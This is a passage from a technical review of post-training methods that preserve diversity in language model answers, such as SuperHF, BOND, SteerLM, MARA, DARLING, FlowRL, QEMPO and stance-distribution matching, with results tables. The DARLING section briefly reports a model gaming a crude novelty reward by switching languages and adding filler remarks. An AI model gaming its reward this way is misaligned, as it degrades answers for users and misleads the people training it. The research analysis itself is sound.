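Keeping several answers per prompt also helps when a reward model does the filtering. Training on the top quarter of the 1,000 answers would leave 250, compared with 121 for best-of-16. Further rounds would still cut the number to about 62 and then 16, so stopping after a few rounds also helps.

Mixing in the original data limits how far an answer's probability can fall. If half of each round's training text comes from the original distribution, no answer's target probability can fall below half its starting value. This protects bad answers as well as good ones. In its summary of research on repeated training, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly reports that replacing the data at every round can lose rare cases, while retaining or accumulating data can prevent the loss.

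*DIVE* (2025) combines two of these remedies by sampling more answers per question and reusing data from all earlier rounds. On two sets of mathematics problems, it increased various measures of diversity by 10 to 45% over ordinary repeated self-training, without lowering quality. Ordinary self-training narrows the model, however, so DIVE may still have lost some of the starting model's variety.

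*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) instead trains several models as a group of agents. Their answers stayed diverse over successive rounds while accuracy on mathematics improved. The diversity is across the group, so a user with access to only one of the models might not benefit from it.

A developer can also filter for variety directly. *No Model Required* (2026) estimates a text's unpredictability from the text alone and uses the estimate to choose training examples. In a controlled experiment with repeated fine-tuning, this worked better than filtering by the probabilities a model assigns. The paper cites Guo and co-authors (2024), who found that variety in sentence structure declined fastest over repeated rounds and that creative tasks suffered most.

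### SuperHF

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, add a KL term to filtered fine-tuning. For each prompt, a LLaMA 7B model writes a batch of answers, such as sixteen, and a reward model keeps the best. The model takes one training step before writing new answers. The loss is

SuperHF loss = KL(selected answers, model) + beta × KL(original model, model)

The term on the left is equivalent to SFT on the selected answers. The other is a forward KL penalty against dropping the original model's answers. For a fixed set of selected answers, the loss is lowest when the model is a mixture of the two distributions, with the original making up beta/(1 + beta) of it. At a beta of 0.35, which the team used in one test, that share is 26%. The KL term therefore does much the same job as mixing in original data. (The equivalence is only approximate in practice, because the loss compares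 distributions one token at a time.)

To detect collapse, the team measured how similar pairs of the model's own answers were using METEOR, a score that normally compares a machine translation with a reference translation. Without the KL term, the model reached the highest reward, but its answers became very similar. Typical signs of collapse were apologetic refusals, irrelevant platitudes, and false claims to work in technical support at a large company. With beta at 0.35, the reward was slightly lower, and the answers were hardly more alike than those of the original LLaMA.

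The team also compared two starting points, the base model and a version given SFT on about 12,000 human-written demonstrations. Starting from the SFT version gave high rewards and diverse answers over a wider range of betas. In a ranking of eight models based on GPT-4's judgements, SuperHF from the SFT version came first, while SuperHF from the base model did worse than SFT alone. This suggests that SFT before filtering can help both quality and variety, perhaps because the model has less to learn from the reward. However, METEOR similarity was measured between pairs of answers from the same test dataset but apparently not to the same prompt, so it detects stock phrases that recur across prompts better than it detects a loss of variety among answers to one prompt.

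SuperHF took about six times as long to train as PPO but was much easier to tune. The reward rose in 85% of its trial runs, compared with 15% of PPO's.

### Teaching a model to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N distillation (BOND) trains a model to match the best-of-N distribution, so that it needs to generate only one sample per answer. Its loss is a weighted average of two KL divergences, one in each direction. One part is SFT on best-of-N samples, which encourages the model to cover all of them. The other part uses a reinforcement learning update, so BOND is only partly an alternative to reinforcement learning. Sessa and colleagues warn that this second part can make the model's entropy collapse if used alone.

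The practical version, J-BOND, uses best-of-2 and a slowly updated copy of the model. For each prompt, the copy writes two answers and the model learns from the better one. The model also writes an answer, and receives a penalty if that answer scores worse than both of the copy's. Because the copy gradually follows the model, training amounts to doubling N repeatedly, and each doubling adds about 0.69 to the KL limit once N is large. In tests on Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence rose steadily during training. J-BOND achieved more reward for a given divergence than standard reinforcement learning, and Google used it for its Gemma 1.1 models. The main results cover reward, divergence and benchmark scores, not diversity, but the theory predicts that answers become less varied the longer training runs.

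Other researchers keep best-of-N at inference and train the model for it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach, which applies the loss to the selected answer, with distillation, which trains the model to produce the winning answer in a single attempt. When the loss depends only on the selected answer, sixteen identical answers are no better than one, so training encourages variety. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that models trained this way learned to mix their best answers with more diverse ones, and that performance improved. The approach needs a reliable way to choose among answers, which is easier for mathematics than for stories.

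### Learning from good and bad text

Filtering throws away most of the text it scores. Conditional training keeps all of it and labels each piece as good or bad. The model learns by ordinary prediction what usually follows each label, and the developer then asks for text that follows the "good" label. With perfect training, the result is

p(y | good) = p(y) × P(good | y) ÷ P(good)

Suppose two openings are equally common, and a scorer labels the rocket opening good 60% of the time and the footprints opening 40%. The model uses them in a 60/40 ratio, compared with about 98/2 under RLHF at a beta of 0.1. If half of all text is labeled good, no answer can become more than twice as likely as it was before.

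SFT on only the good text has the same target distribution as conditioning, so in theory conditioning has no advantage over this kind of filtering. In practice, conditioning might still keep more variety, because the model learns facts and phrasing from the whole dataset instead of training repeatedly on a small selection.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested both methods from the start of training. They trained small models with 124 million parameters, using automatic scores for offensive language, personal information and Python code style. For conditional training, they put a marker before each sentence or line of code to label it good or bad. This cut the average score for offensive language from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and largely preserved the model's abilities on language tasks. Filtering also removed much of the unwanted text,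 but it damaged general abilities more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

The team also measured diversity as the entropy of the words in 2,048 samples. Diversity fell under conditional training and fell less under filtering, though neither caused a collapse. This is the only direct measurement here, and it doesn't support the idea that learning from all the data keeps more variety. The evidence is limited because it covers only wording in unprompted text from very small models.

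*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from two labels to 844 features of the upcoming text, in a 3-billion-parameter model. The goal is stronger control, but a large set of labels could also provide variety if a user requested different features each time.

### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied conditioning to chat models in *SteerLM*. They first trained a model to rate answers from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, humour, creativity and toxicity. They used it to label about 350,000 further conversations, then ran SFT with the ratings included in the prompt. The resulting model wrote answers with quality set to 9 and the other attributes varied. The rating model labelled these answers with the values they had actually achieved, and a second round of SFT used them as training data.

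GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 prompts. The 43-billion-parameter SteerLM earned 104% of ChatGPT-3.5's total and a 13-billion-parameter version earned 103%, compared with 94% for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA trained with RLHF. The base models and data also differed, so these scores don't show how much of the gap came from the training method. Nor do they measure variety, because SteerLM always chose the most likely token and would have given the same answer each time. A user could get different answers by changing the humour or creativity setting, but the model would still not vary its answers to an unchanged request.

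Conditioning also depends on whether the model follows the labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM training does not force answers to match the requested attributes. Its revised version samples several answers and adds a KL loss that moves the model towards those that match. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from the SFT model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model gave the text low probability. A model conditioned on written feedback instead of numbers stayed close to the SFT model. The reimplementation differed from the original SteerLM, so the drift may not be typical. High perplexity can also make a model's text look varied when it is only getting worse.

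## Reinforcement learning aimed at a spread of good answers

Filtering avoids reinforcement learning but still concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Other methods keep reinforcement learning but change its target distribution so that every good answer gets substantial probability. Most of these score answers as the model writes them, whereas offline methods such as DivPO and GDPO pursue a similar aim with preference pairs. Researchers have tested only three of the reinforcement learning methods on open-ended chat. The evidence for the others comes from mathematics, code, puzzles and similar tasks where a program can check the answer.

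### Correcting the reward: MARA

Under the usual RLHF target, two equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.003 stay at odds of 100 to 1, whatever the value of beta. GX-Chen and colleagues propose to cancel this difference by raising the reward of the rarer answer. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes one step of ordinary reinforcement learning. In each batch of sampled answers, it takes those whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one most likely under the reference model as the anchor. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

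new reward(y) = r(anchor) + beta × log( ref(anchor) ÷ ref(y) )

With beta at 0.1, the rarer answer's reward rises by 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. If both answers originally had a reward of 1, the target formula now gives the common one a weight of 0.3 × exp(10) and the rare one 0.003 × exp(14.6). These weights are about equal. Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards, so bad answers stay rare.

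The method ignores differences in quality above the threshold. If the threshold is 7, an explanation of the Moon landing that scores 7.2 gets the same target probability as one that scores 9. For chat, where no natural cut-off exists, the team set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores.

MARA needs no measure of how much two answers differ, which makes it easy to add to existing training programs. But it equalises the probabilities of complete texts rather than of ideas. If there are 1,000 good ways to word an explanation that opens with the rocket and ten for one that opens with the trip home, the target distribution still favours the rocket opening by 100 to 1. The correction also applies only to answers that the model samples, and an answer with a probability of 0.003 appears in fewer than 5% of batches of sixteen.

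In the experiment where a small model had to output 1 or 2, nearly all the standard runs settled on one number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

The chat experiment is more relevant to helpfulness. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real users' prompts with a reward model, then tested it on prompts from NoveltyBench. They compared MARA with two standard algorithms, RLOO and GRPO. A second reward model, not used in training, also scored the answers.

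| Model | Training reward | Second model's reward | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with a forward KL penalty did best on the second model's reward and on the number of distinct answers. Its gain in distinct answers was about twice the margin of error, while the gain with reverse KL was within the margin of error. Embedding diversity fell under every method, including MARA. The standard algorithms had reduced the number of distinct answers only slightly, so there was little collapse for MARA to prevent.

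### Diversity as part of the reward: DARLING

A more direct approach is to reward an answer for differing from the model's other answers to the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, such as eight, and a classifier judges whether the two answers in each pair mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. DARLING multiplies this by the reward model's score to get the reward, and otherwise trains much as GRPO does.

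Suppose a group contains four explanations of the Moon landing. Two open with the rocket and score 2.0 each, one opens with the footprints and scores 1.8, and one opens with the trip home and scores 1.7. By quality alone, the rocket answers are above the group's average, so training makes them more likely. Now multiply each answer's score by the fraction of the other answers that differ from it. Each rocket answer differs from only two of the other three, so its score falls to 1.33, while the other two answers keep their full scores. The average is now 1.54, so training favours the footprints and the trip home. If the rocket opening later became rare, training would favour it again.

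Multiplying an answer's quality score by its diversity score protects quality when wrong answers score zero, because novelty can't raise a score of zero. This works less well with a reward model, because its training normally determines only the differences between scores, and a bad answer's score can be negative. Multiplying a negative score by a small diversity value brings it closer to zero, so a common bad answer is penalized less than an unusual one.

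The team trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. The win rates below are adjusted for length and use GPT-4o as the judge. The last column shows how many of ten answers were distinct on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B before this training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
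| GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a chat model more helpful without making its answers less varied, but part of the gain in quality doesn't come from the diversity reward. GRPO normally divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, and DARLING omits this step. When Li and colleagues also removed it from GRPO, the 8B model's win rate rose to 52.6%, cutting DARLING's lead to 2.6 points. The number of distinct answers rose only to 2.28, which suggests that the diversity reward accounts for most of the added variety.

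The diversity result also has a weakness, because DARLING optimised something very close to the test. The team trained its classifier on the human labels collected for NoveltyBench, then used NoveltyBench to measure diversity. The share of four-word phrases that were distinct rose too, but only from 93.9% to 96.0% for the 8B model.

Not every kind of prompt benefited. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error. One of the paper's examples shows a possible drawback. A user asked for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from, with no explanation. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING model gave more varied answers, naming Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it added a long justification each time.

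For mathematics, the team trained a different classifier on another model's judgements of whether two solutions were equivalent. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model's average accuracy on four competitions from 14.3% to 23.4% with one try per problem, and DARLING raised it to 26.9%. With 128 tries, the base model solved 50.2% of problems, GRPO 53.4% and DARLING 61.0%. The RL-Zero models in the Olmo 3 study kept their variety but gained little accuracy, whereas here both improved. On the hardest competition, GRPO solved slightly fewer problems than the base model in 128 tries (26.7% against 27.1%), while DARLING solved 39.2%.

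The classifier matters because models exploit cruder measures. When the team rewarded four-word phrases that appeared in no other answer, the mathematics model learned to switch languages or add remarks on the problem's difficulty. Its accuracy on one try fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's. In chat, the same reward matched DARLING's quality but produced only 3.59 distinct answers.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

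Reinforcement learning can also train a model to match an explicit target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues cite earlier examples. Korbak and co-authors (2022) studied distribution matching for fine-tuning language models without making them forget what they had learned. Go and co-authors (2023) aligned models with preferences by minimising f-divergences, the family of distance measures that f-DPO also uses. Recent methods apply the idea to models that reason at length.

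Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from generative flow networks, which GDPO also uses. A small extra network estimates log Z. For each sampled answer, training then reduces the squared mismatch

( log Z + log p(y) − 15 × r(y) − log ref(y) )²

If the mismatch is zero for every answer, p(y) equals ref(y) × exp(15 × r(y)) ÷ Z. This is the ordinary RLHF target with a beta of 1/15, or about 0.067, so equally good answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. FlowRL therefore doesn't promote rare good answers as MARA does, although its description as "matching the full reward distribution" might suggest otherwise. In practice, FlowRL also divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length, because long solutions otherwise made training unstable. Taken literally, that change makes reward gaps count once per token, which sharpens the target for long answers.

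FlowRL still did well on mathematics. On six tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48.4% after FlowRL, 43.3% after PPO and 38.3% after GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% after FlowRL and 32.5% after GRPO, although FlowRL trailed GRPO by ten points on one competition. FlowRL also led on three programming tests. When GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of solutions to competition problems, FlowRL's score was nearly twice PPO's. Since the target has the same form as RLHF's, the gains may come from how training approaches that target.

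Inverse probability scaling (January 2026) divides each reward by the outcome's probability. Sinha and colleagues traced collapse to common outcomes getting larger updates than equally good rare ones, and the division cancels this advantage. In their simplified model, training then makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. If the three Moon openings have rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.7, their probabilities become 36%, 33% and 31%, compared with 87%, 10% and 3% under RLHF at a beta of 0.1. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes a related argument and proposes an update rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

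The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from how often each answer appears among the samples. If 12 of 16 samples reach one correct answer and one sample reaches another, the method divides their rewards by 0.75 and 0.0625, so the rare answer's reward is twelve times as large. A minimum value for the estimate keeps the rewards for rare answers from becoming extreme.

Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers, all of them listed. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model found.

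| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs consistent with the data | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3D shapes consistent with a view from above | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Logical rules for gene interactions | 10% | 11% | 61% |

These are large gains, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal puzzles, the recovery rate ranged from 18% to 44% across group sizes and minimum values, with no consistent trend. The method also preserves variety only in outcomes. In a grid experiment, the model kept reaching both goals but used only a few of the paths to each.

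Applying it to chat would require a way to decide when two answers count as the same outcome. Long answers are almost never identical, so each of sixteen samples would have an estimated probability of 1/16, and dividing by the same number would not change the balance between them. Proportional rewards would also give mediocre answers too much probability when answers are scored on a scale. If one kind of answer scores 9 and ninety mediocre kinds score 3, the best kind gets only about 3% of the probability.

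*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduces Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), a smaller addition to GRPO. DMPO computes two shares for each answer in a sampled group. The target share is proportional to exp(r ÷ alpha), where r is the answer's reward and alpha controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. The model's share is proportional to the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. DMPO adds the average squared difference between the two shares to the GRPO loss. If a group contains two correct solutions with model shares of 62% and 38%, the target is 50/50, so training pushes the model's shares closer together.

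The target contains no reference probabilities, so DMPO can promote a rare solution once the model has sampled it. But if two solutions have the same average probability per token and one is 100 tokens longer, the longer one as a whole remains far less likely. DMPO also does not protect solutions missing from the sampled group.

The main test used optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, which have many valid answers but few good ones. DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% in quality on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4%. DMPO also improved performance on mathematics by 2.0%. These results measure the quality of the solutions, so they are only indirect evidence of variety.

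### Variety as the goal, quality as the constraint

Instead of maximising reward, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, maximise entropy, on condition that the average reward is at least as high as RLHF's. The resulting target is

target(y) ∝ exp( lambda × r(y) )

where the constraint determines lambda. The reference model has disappeared, so equally good answers get equal probability. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model.

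Both versions can learn from preference pairs, and all the chat evidence comes from training them that way. With preference pairs, the QEMPO loss is SimPO's without the division by length and the margin. The QEMPO-KL loss has exactly the same form as Soft Preference Learning's, with an alpha of 0.014 and a beta of 0.01 in the main experiments. The paper presents Soft Preference Learning as a different and less stable method, but any difference between the two methods' results must come from the settings or from chance.

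The team trained four Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with a baseline labelled RLHF, QEMPO raised the average of three diversity scores by 3 to 6% on every model. GPT-4o also rated QEMPO's MT-Bench answers slightly higher on every model, but for the two larger models the improvement was at most 0.04 points out of 10, which is within the variation between runs. QEMPO therefore added a little variety without a measurable loss of quality, a more modest result than DARLING's.

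The reinforcement learning version was tested only on mathematics. At first, entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply. When a wrong answer gets no reward, the model can still improve its objective by becoming more random, which makes further errors more likely. Pan and colleagues fixed this by applying the entropy term only to correct answers. Accuracy on one try then stayed close to RLHF's, and the model solved a larger share of problems when given many tries, especially on hard tests.

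A KL penalty can also limit what the model forgets. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the loss of pass@k to the usual reverse KL penalty and replace it with divergences such as forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. Their method, DPH-RL, computes the penalty on answers drawn from the initial model, an approach they compare to rehearsal. Those samples still include answers that the model in training has stopped producing, so the penalty keeps up their probability.

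*The Choice of Divergence* reports better results on mathematics and database queries, both on one try and on several, and less forgetting of other skills. These results can be right even if, as GX-Chen and colleagues warn, a forward KL penalty does not by itself guarantee coverage. Rehearsal can stop a model from losing solutions it already produces fairly often, but it can't make a solution with a probability of 0.003 as common as one with a probability of 0.3.

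### Which methods have been tried on chat

| Method | Equally good answers under its target | Open-ended chat | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | Equal probability | 1.7B model | Choosing 1 or 2 |
| DARLING | Bonus for differing from the group | 8B and 70B models | Competition mathematics |
| FlowRL | Reference odds | Not tested | Mathematics, code |
| Inverse probability scaling | Equal probability | Not tested | Puzzles |
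| DMPO | Equal probability per token | Not tested | Optimisation, mathematics |
| QEMPO | Equal probability | 1B to 8B models, preference pairs only | Mathematics |
| DPH-RL | Reference odds, with forward KL | Not tested | Mathematics, database queries |

In all three chat experiments, reward models or other language models rated the answers, so it remains unknown whether people would prefer them. QEMPO's models scored almost the same as before on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests that the added variety did not reduce their general knowledge.

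### When the reward is wrong

Promoting rare answers removes a safeguard against reward model errors. Under the ordinary target, odd or incoherent text stays rare even when the reward model overrates it, because the reference model gives it a very low probability. Suppose a good answer has a reference probability of 0.3, and 1,000 strange answers, each with a reference probability of one in a million, get the same high score. Under the ordinary target, the strange answers together appear about once for every 300 times the good answer appears. Under MARA's target, each strange answer is as likely as the good one, so together they make up 99.9% of the output.

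Training would have to sample those answers before it could promote them. Together they have a 0.1% chance of appearing in any one sample, so the chance of seeing one is small for a single prompt but not over a long training run. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA in effect weakens the KL penalty for answers with high rewards, which is safe only if the rewards are accurate. In their chat experiment, the second reward model scored MARA's answers above GRPO's, so there was no sign that inaccurate rewards had misled training, although two reward models can make the same errors. QEMPO's target has no reference model and would be exposed to the same errors. Sinha and colleagues warn that better coverage can preserve undesirable kinds of answer if the reward does not penalise them enough.

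Dividing by the spread of scores in a group gives every group the same influence on training, which can also amplify random errors in the scores. If eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only by noise of 0.01, the division turns that noise into advantages of about 1, as large as those from a group with real differences in quality. In DARLING's experiments, keeping the division reduced the 8B model's distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35 and its win rate from 55.2% to 51.6%. The division made little difference in mathematics, where the check gives exact scores of 0 or 1.

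## Range of viewpoints and the ability to follow a user's perspective

A model can vary its answers without varying its views. Asked whether to plan a trip in detail, it might recommend a firm itinerary in sixteen different ways and never suggest leaving the days open. Distinct-n would count that as variety. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, instead compares the views in a model's answers with the views that people support or consider defensible:

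coverage = views on both lists ÷ views on the people's list

validity = views on both lists ÷ views on the model's list

Paraphrases count as one view. If people hold four defensible views about planning a trip, sixteen answers that all recommend a firm itinerary have a coverage of 1/4 and a validity of 1. If the answers instead express five views, including three of those four, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. Validity keeps a model from scoring well by adding views that nobody holds. Both scores depend on who drew up the list of defensible views.

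*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes several ways for a model to represent different views. Under Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions a public considers reasonable, the model presents all the reasonable answers, possibly in a single reply. Under distributional pluralism, the model expresses each view across repeated answers in proportion to how common it is in a population. Under steerable pluralism, the model takes whichever perspective the prompt asks for.

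### A firm default and high steerability

The success of Verbalized Sampling suggests that a model with a narrow default may still be able to express other views. A helpful model may need both a firm default and high steerability, because users usually want one dependable answer when they give no context and want the model to use any context they do give. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but stops when it learns that the user is vegan. An assistant that chose recipes at random would offer more variety but would still serve the vegan badly.

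Models can also adapt too much to the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. Users who mention an opinion are not necessarily asking to hear only that side.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training that narrows a model's default answers also makes the model harder to steer. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday questions, such as one about planning a trip, with two possible answers each. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them. Each question concerns one of six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism, or comfort with uncertainty versus a wish for structure.

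For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made twelve runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then tested the models on new questions, including questions on work and family, two topics left out of training. In the default test, they asked each question neutrally. In the steering test, they told the model to answer according to one side, and in the recognition test, they asked it which answer matched a described side. In the steering and recognition tests, a model succeeded on a question only if it got both sides right.

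The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 with SFT. The last row shows a repair that the researchers tried afterwards.

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows both sides on request | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After training on recognition questions | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The default figure before training is 50% because it averages runs that trained models towards opposite sides. Steerability fell to 27% after only 48 of roughly 1,400 training steps. The results were almost the same on work and family questions, so the models had learned a general lean rather than just answers to particular questions.

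DPO also made the default almost completely one-sided at every strength of the KL penalty (beta), but its effect on steerability depended on beta. GPT-4.1 mini could follow both sides on fewer than 25% of questions at a beta of 0.05, and on more than 80% at a beta of 2. At least in this test, a model could therefore have a firm default and still be highly steerable.

With RLHF, Llama chose the trained side on 52% of questions when the penalty weight, beta, was 0.2, and on 92% when it was 0.001. Steerability fell during training at every setting, and faster when the penalty was weak. Reward models were also trained on simulated raters who disagreed. At the weakest penalty, a 75/25 split among raters produced as strong a default as unanimous raters did. With a 55/45 split, the model still chose the majority's side 70% of the time, as one would expect given that RLHF amplifies majority preferences.

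The loss was milder when the models wrote answers in their own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side and 4 is neutral. When the researchers asked for the side that training opposed, the average score fell from 6.28 before SFT to 5.12 afterwards. Many models that could no longer pick the opposing answer from two options could still argue for it. For RLHF, beta had the opposite effect on written answers from its effect on multiple-choice answers. Averaged over both requested sides, models trained at a beta of 0.1 scored 4.31, and those trained at 0.001 scored 5.38. The multiple-choice figures for RLHF are also less reliable, because the trained models put on average at most 41% of their probability on the two answer letters.

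The researchers made the training one-sided to isolate its effect. Commercial post-training mixes many goals and values, so these figures do not estimate how much steerability an ordinary chatbot has lost. Each configuration was run only once.

### Failing to recognise the requested view

A model might fail to follow a requested view because it cannot identify which answer expresses that view, or because it can but picks the other answer. Dierking and colleagues found that in most cases where a model failed to follow the view, it also failed to identify the matching answer to the same question. Only a small share of these failures looked like refusals.

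They then took the Llama models that had lost their steerability and trained them only on recognition questions. The models could again follow either side on 95% of questions (see table), and they mostly kept the default that the one-sided training had given them. Their written answers also recovered, averaging 6.63 across both requested sides, compared with 6.28 before any training. However, one of the twelve models lost most of its trained default, and another produced valid written answers only 21% of the time.

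The quick recovery suggests that the models had retained their knowledge of the opposing views, but it does not prove that failed recognition caused the failed steering. The researchers note that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. A simpler explanation for the joint decline is that a model with a strong habit of picking the trained side will pick it in both tests, whatever the question.

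Results on a second dataset further weaken the link between steerability and recognition. The team repeated the SFT experiment on 719 political questions from Pew surveys, on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans took opposite positions. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition questions still raised steerability, to 66%, without changing the default.

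### Choosing the mix of views

Restoring steerability does nothing for users who never state a perspective. For them, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching (SDM), in which the developer chooses how often each view should appear. Soft Preference Learning can reproduce the raters' own split, whereas here the chosen mix is independent of the reward. The model maximises the usual RLHF objective under a constraint:

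KL(the model's mix of views, chosen mix) ≤ tolerance

In practice, a penalty of strength g replaces the fixed limit. The best model then expresses each view with a share proportional to

(share under RLHF)^(1 − a) × (chosen share)^a, where a = g ÷ (beta + g)

Suppose raters favor a firm itinerary 60/40, RLHF has turned that split into odds of 58 to 1, and the developer wants an even mix. The odds fall to 7.6 to 1 (88/12) if g equals beta, and to 1.5 to 1 (60/40) if g is nine times beta.

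The constraint provably changes only the share of answers that express each view. Within each view, answers keep the relative probabilities they have under RLHF, so the best answers for a flexible trip remain the most likely answers of that kind. Any narrowness within a view therefore remains too. A model could express both views in the proportions the developer wants but always word each one the same way.

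Training works as follows:

1. A judge model reads each prompt and decides whether the chosen dimension is relevant to it.
2. The model in training writes eight answers to each prompt, and the judge places every answer to a relevant prompt on a scale from 1 to 7.
3. A running tally records how common each position has been in roughly the last 256 judged answers.
4. Each of these answers earns log(chosen share ÷ recent share) on top of the reward model's score. A position that should appear 25% of the time but has appeared only 5% of the time earns a bonus of 1.6, and an overused position loses reward.
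5. A PPO-style update with the usual KL penalty makes answers with above-average totals more likely.

The team tested SDM in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one, the reward favoured competitive achievement, and the chosen mix for questions about authority was half the answers on each side and none neutral. The model's preference for achievement rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence between its answers about authority and the chosen mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the reward favoured indulgence over restraint, and the chosen mix applied to questions about individualism. The divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both dimensions.

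These results are preliminary, and the judge that measured success was also used in training. SDM also matches the mix across all relevant prompts, so it does not necessarily increase the diversity of responses to any one prompt. For example, a model could satisfy it by always recommending a firm itinerary for trips and flexibility for weddings. The researchers have not yet tested whether SDM preserves steerability.

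### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can try to satisfy every group of users instead of setting a mix of views. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin *MaxMin-RLHF* with the problem that a single reward model fails when groups disagree. They mixed preferences from two simulated groups of users. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

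MaxMin-RLHF trains a reward model for each group of users without being told which group each user belongs to. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the average reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

This objective produces variety only when no compromise exists. Suppose one group gives a firm itinerary a reward of 1 and a flexible one 0, and the other group does the reverse. If we ignore the KL penalty, the best model recommends each half the time, regardless of the groups' sizes, and each group gets an average reward of 0.5. If both groups would give a loose outline 0.8, the best model recommends the outline every time. In one of the paper's experiments, most simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority wanted them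 short, and the trained model wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

In a larger test, GPT-4 compared the trained models with the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model they had started from. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. RLHF with a single reward model won 55% and 45%, respectively, when one group outnumbered the other ten to one. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 simulated the users as well as judging the responses. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and that using several reward models with reinforcement learning is expensive.

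### Spectrum Tuning

Dierking and colleagues measured steerability by explicitly telling the model which view to express. Often a model has to infer the view from examples, such as a person's earlier survey answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on tasks that require this kind of inference. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, where examples only elicit knowledge the model already has, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

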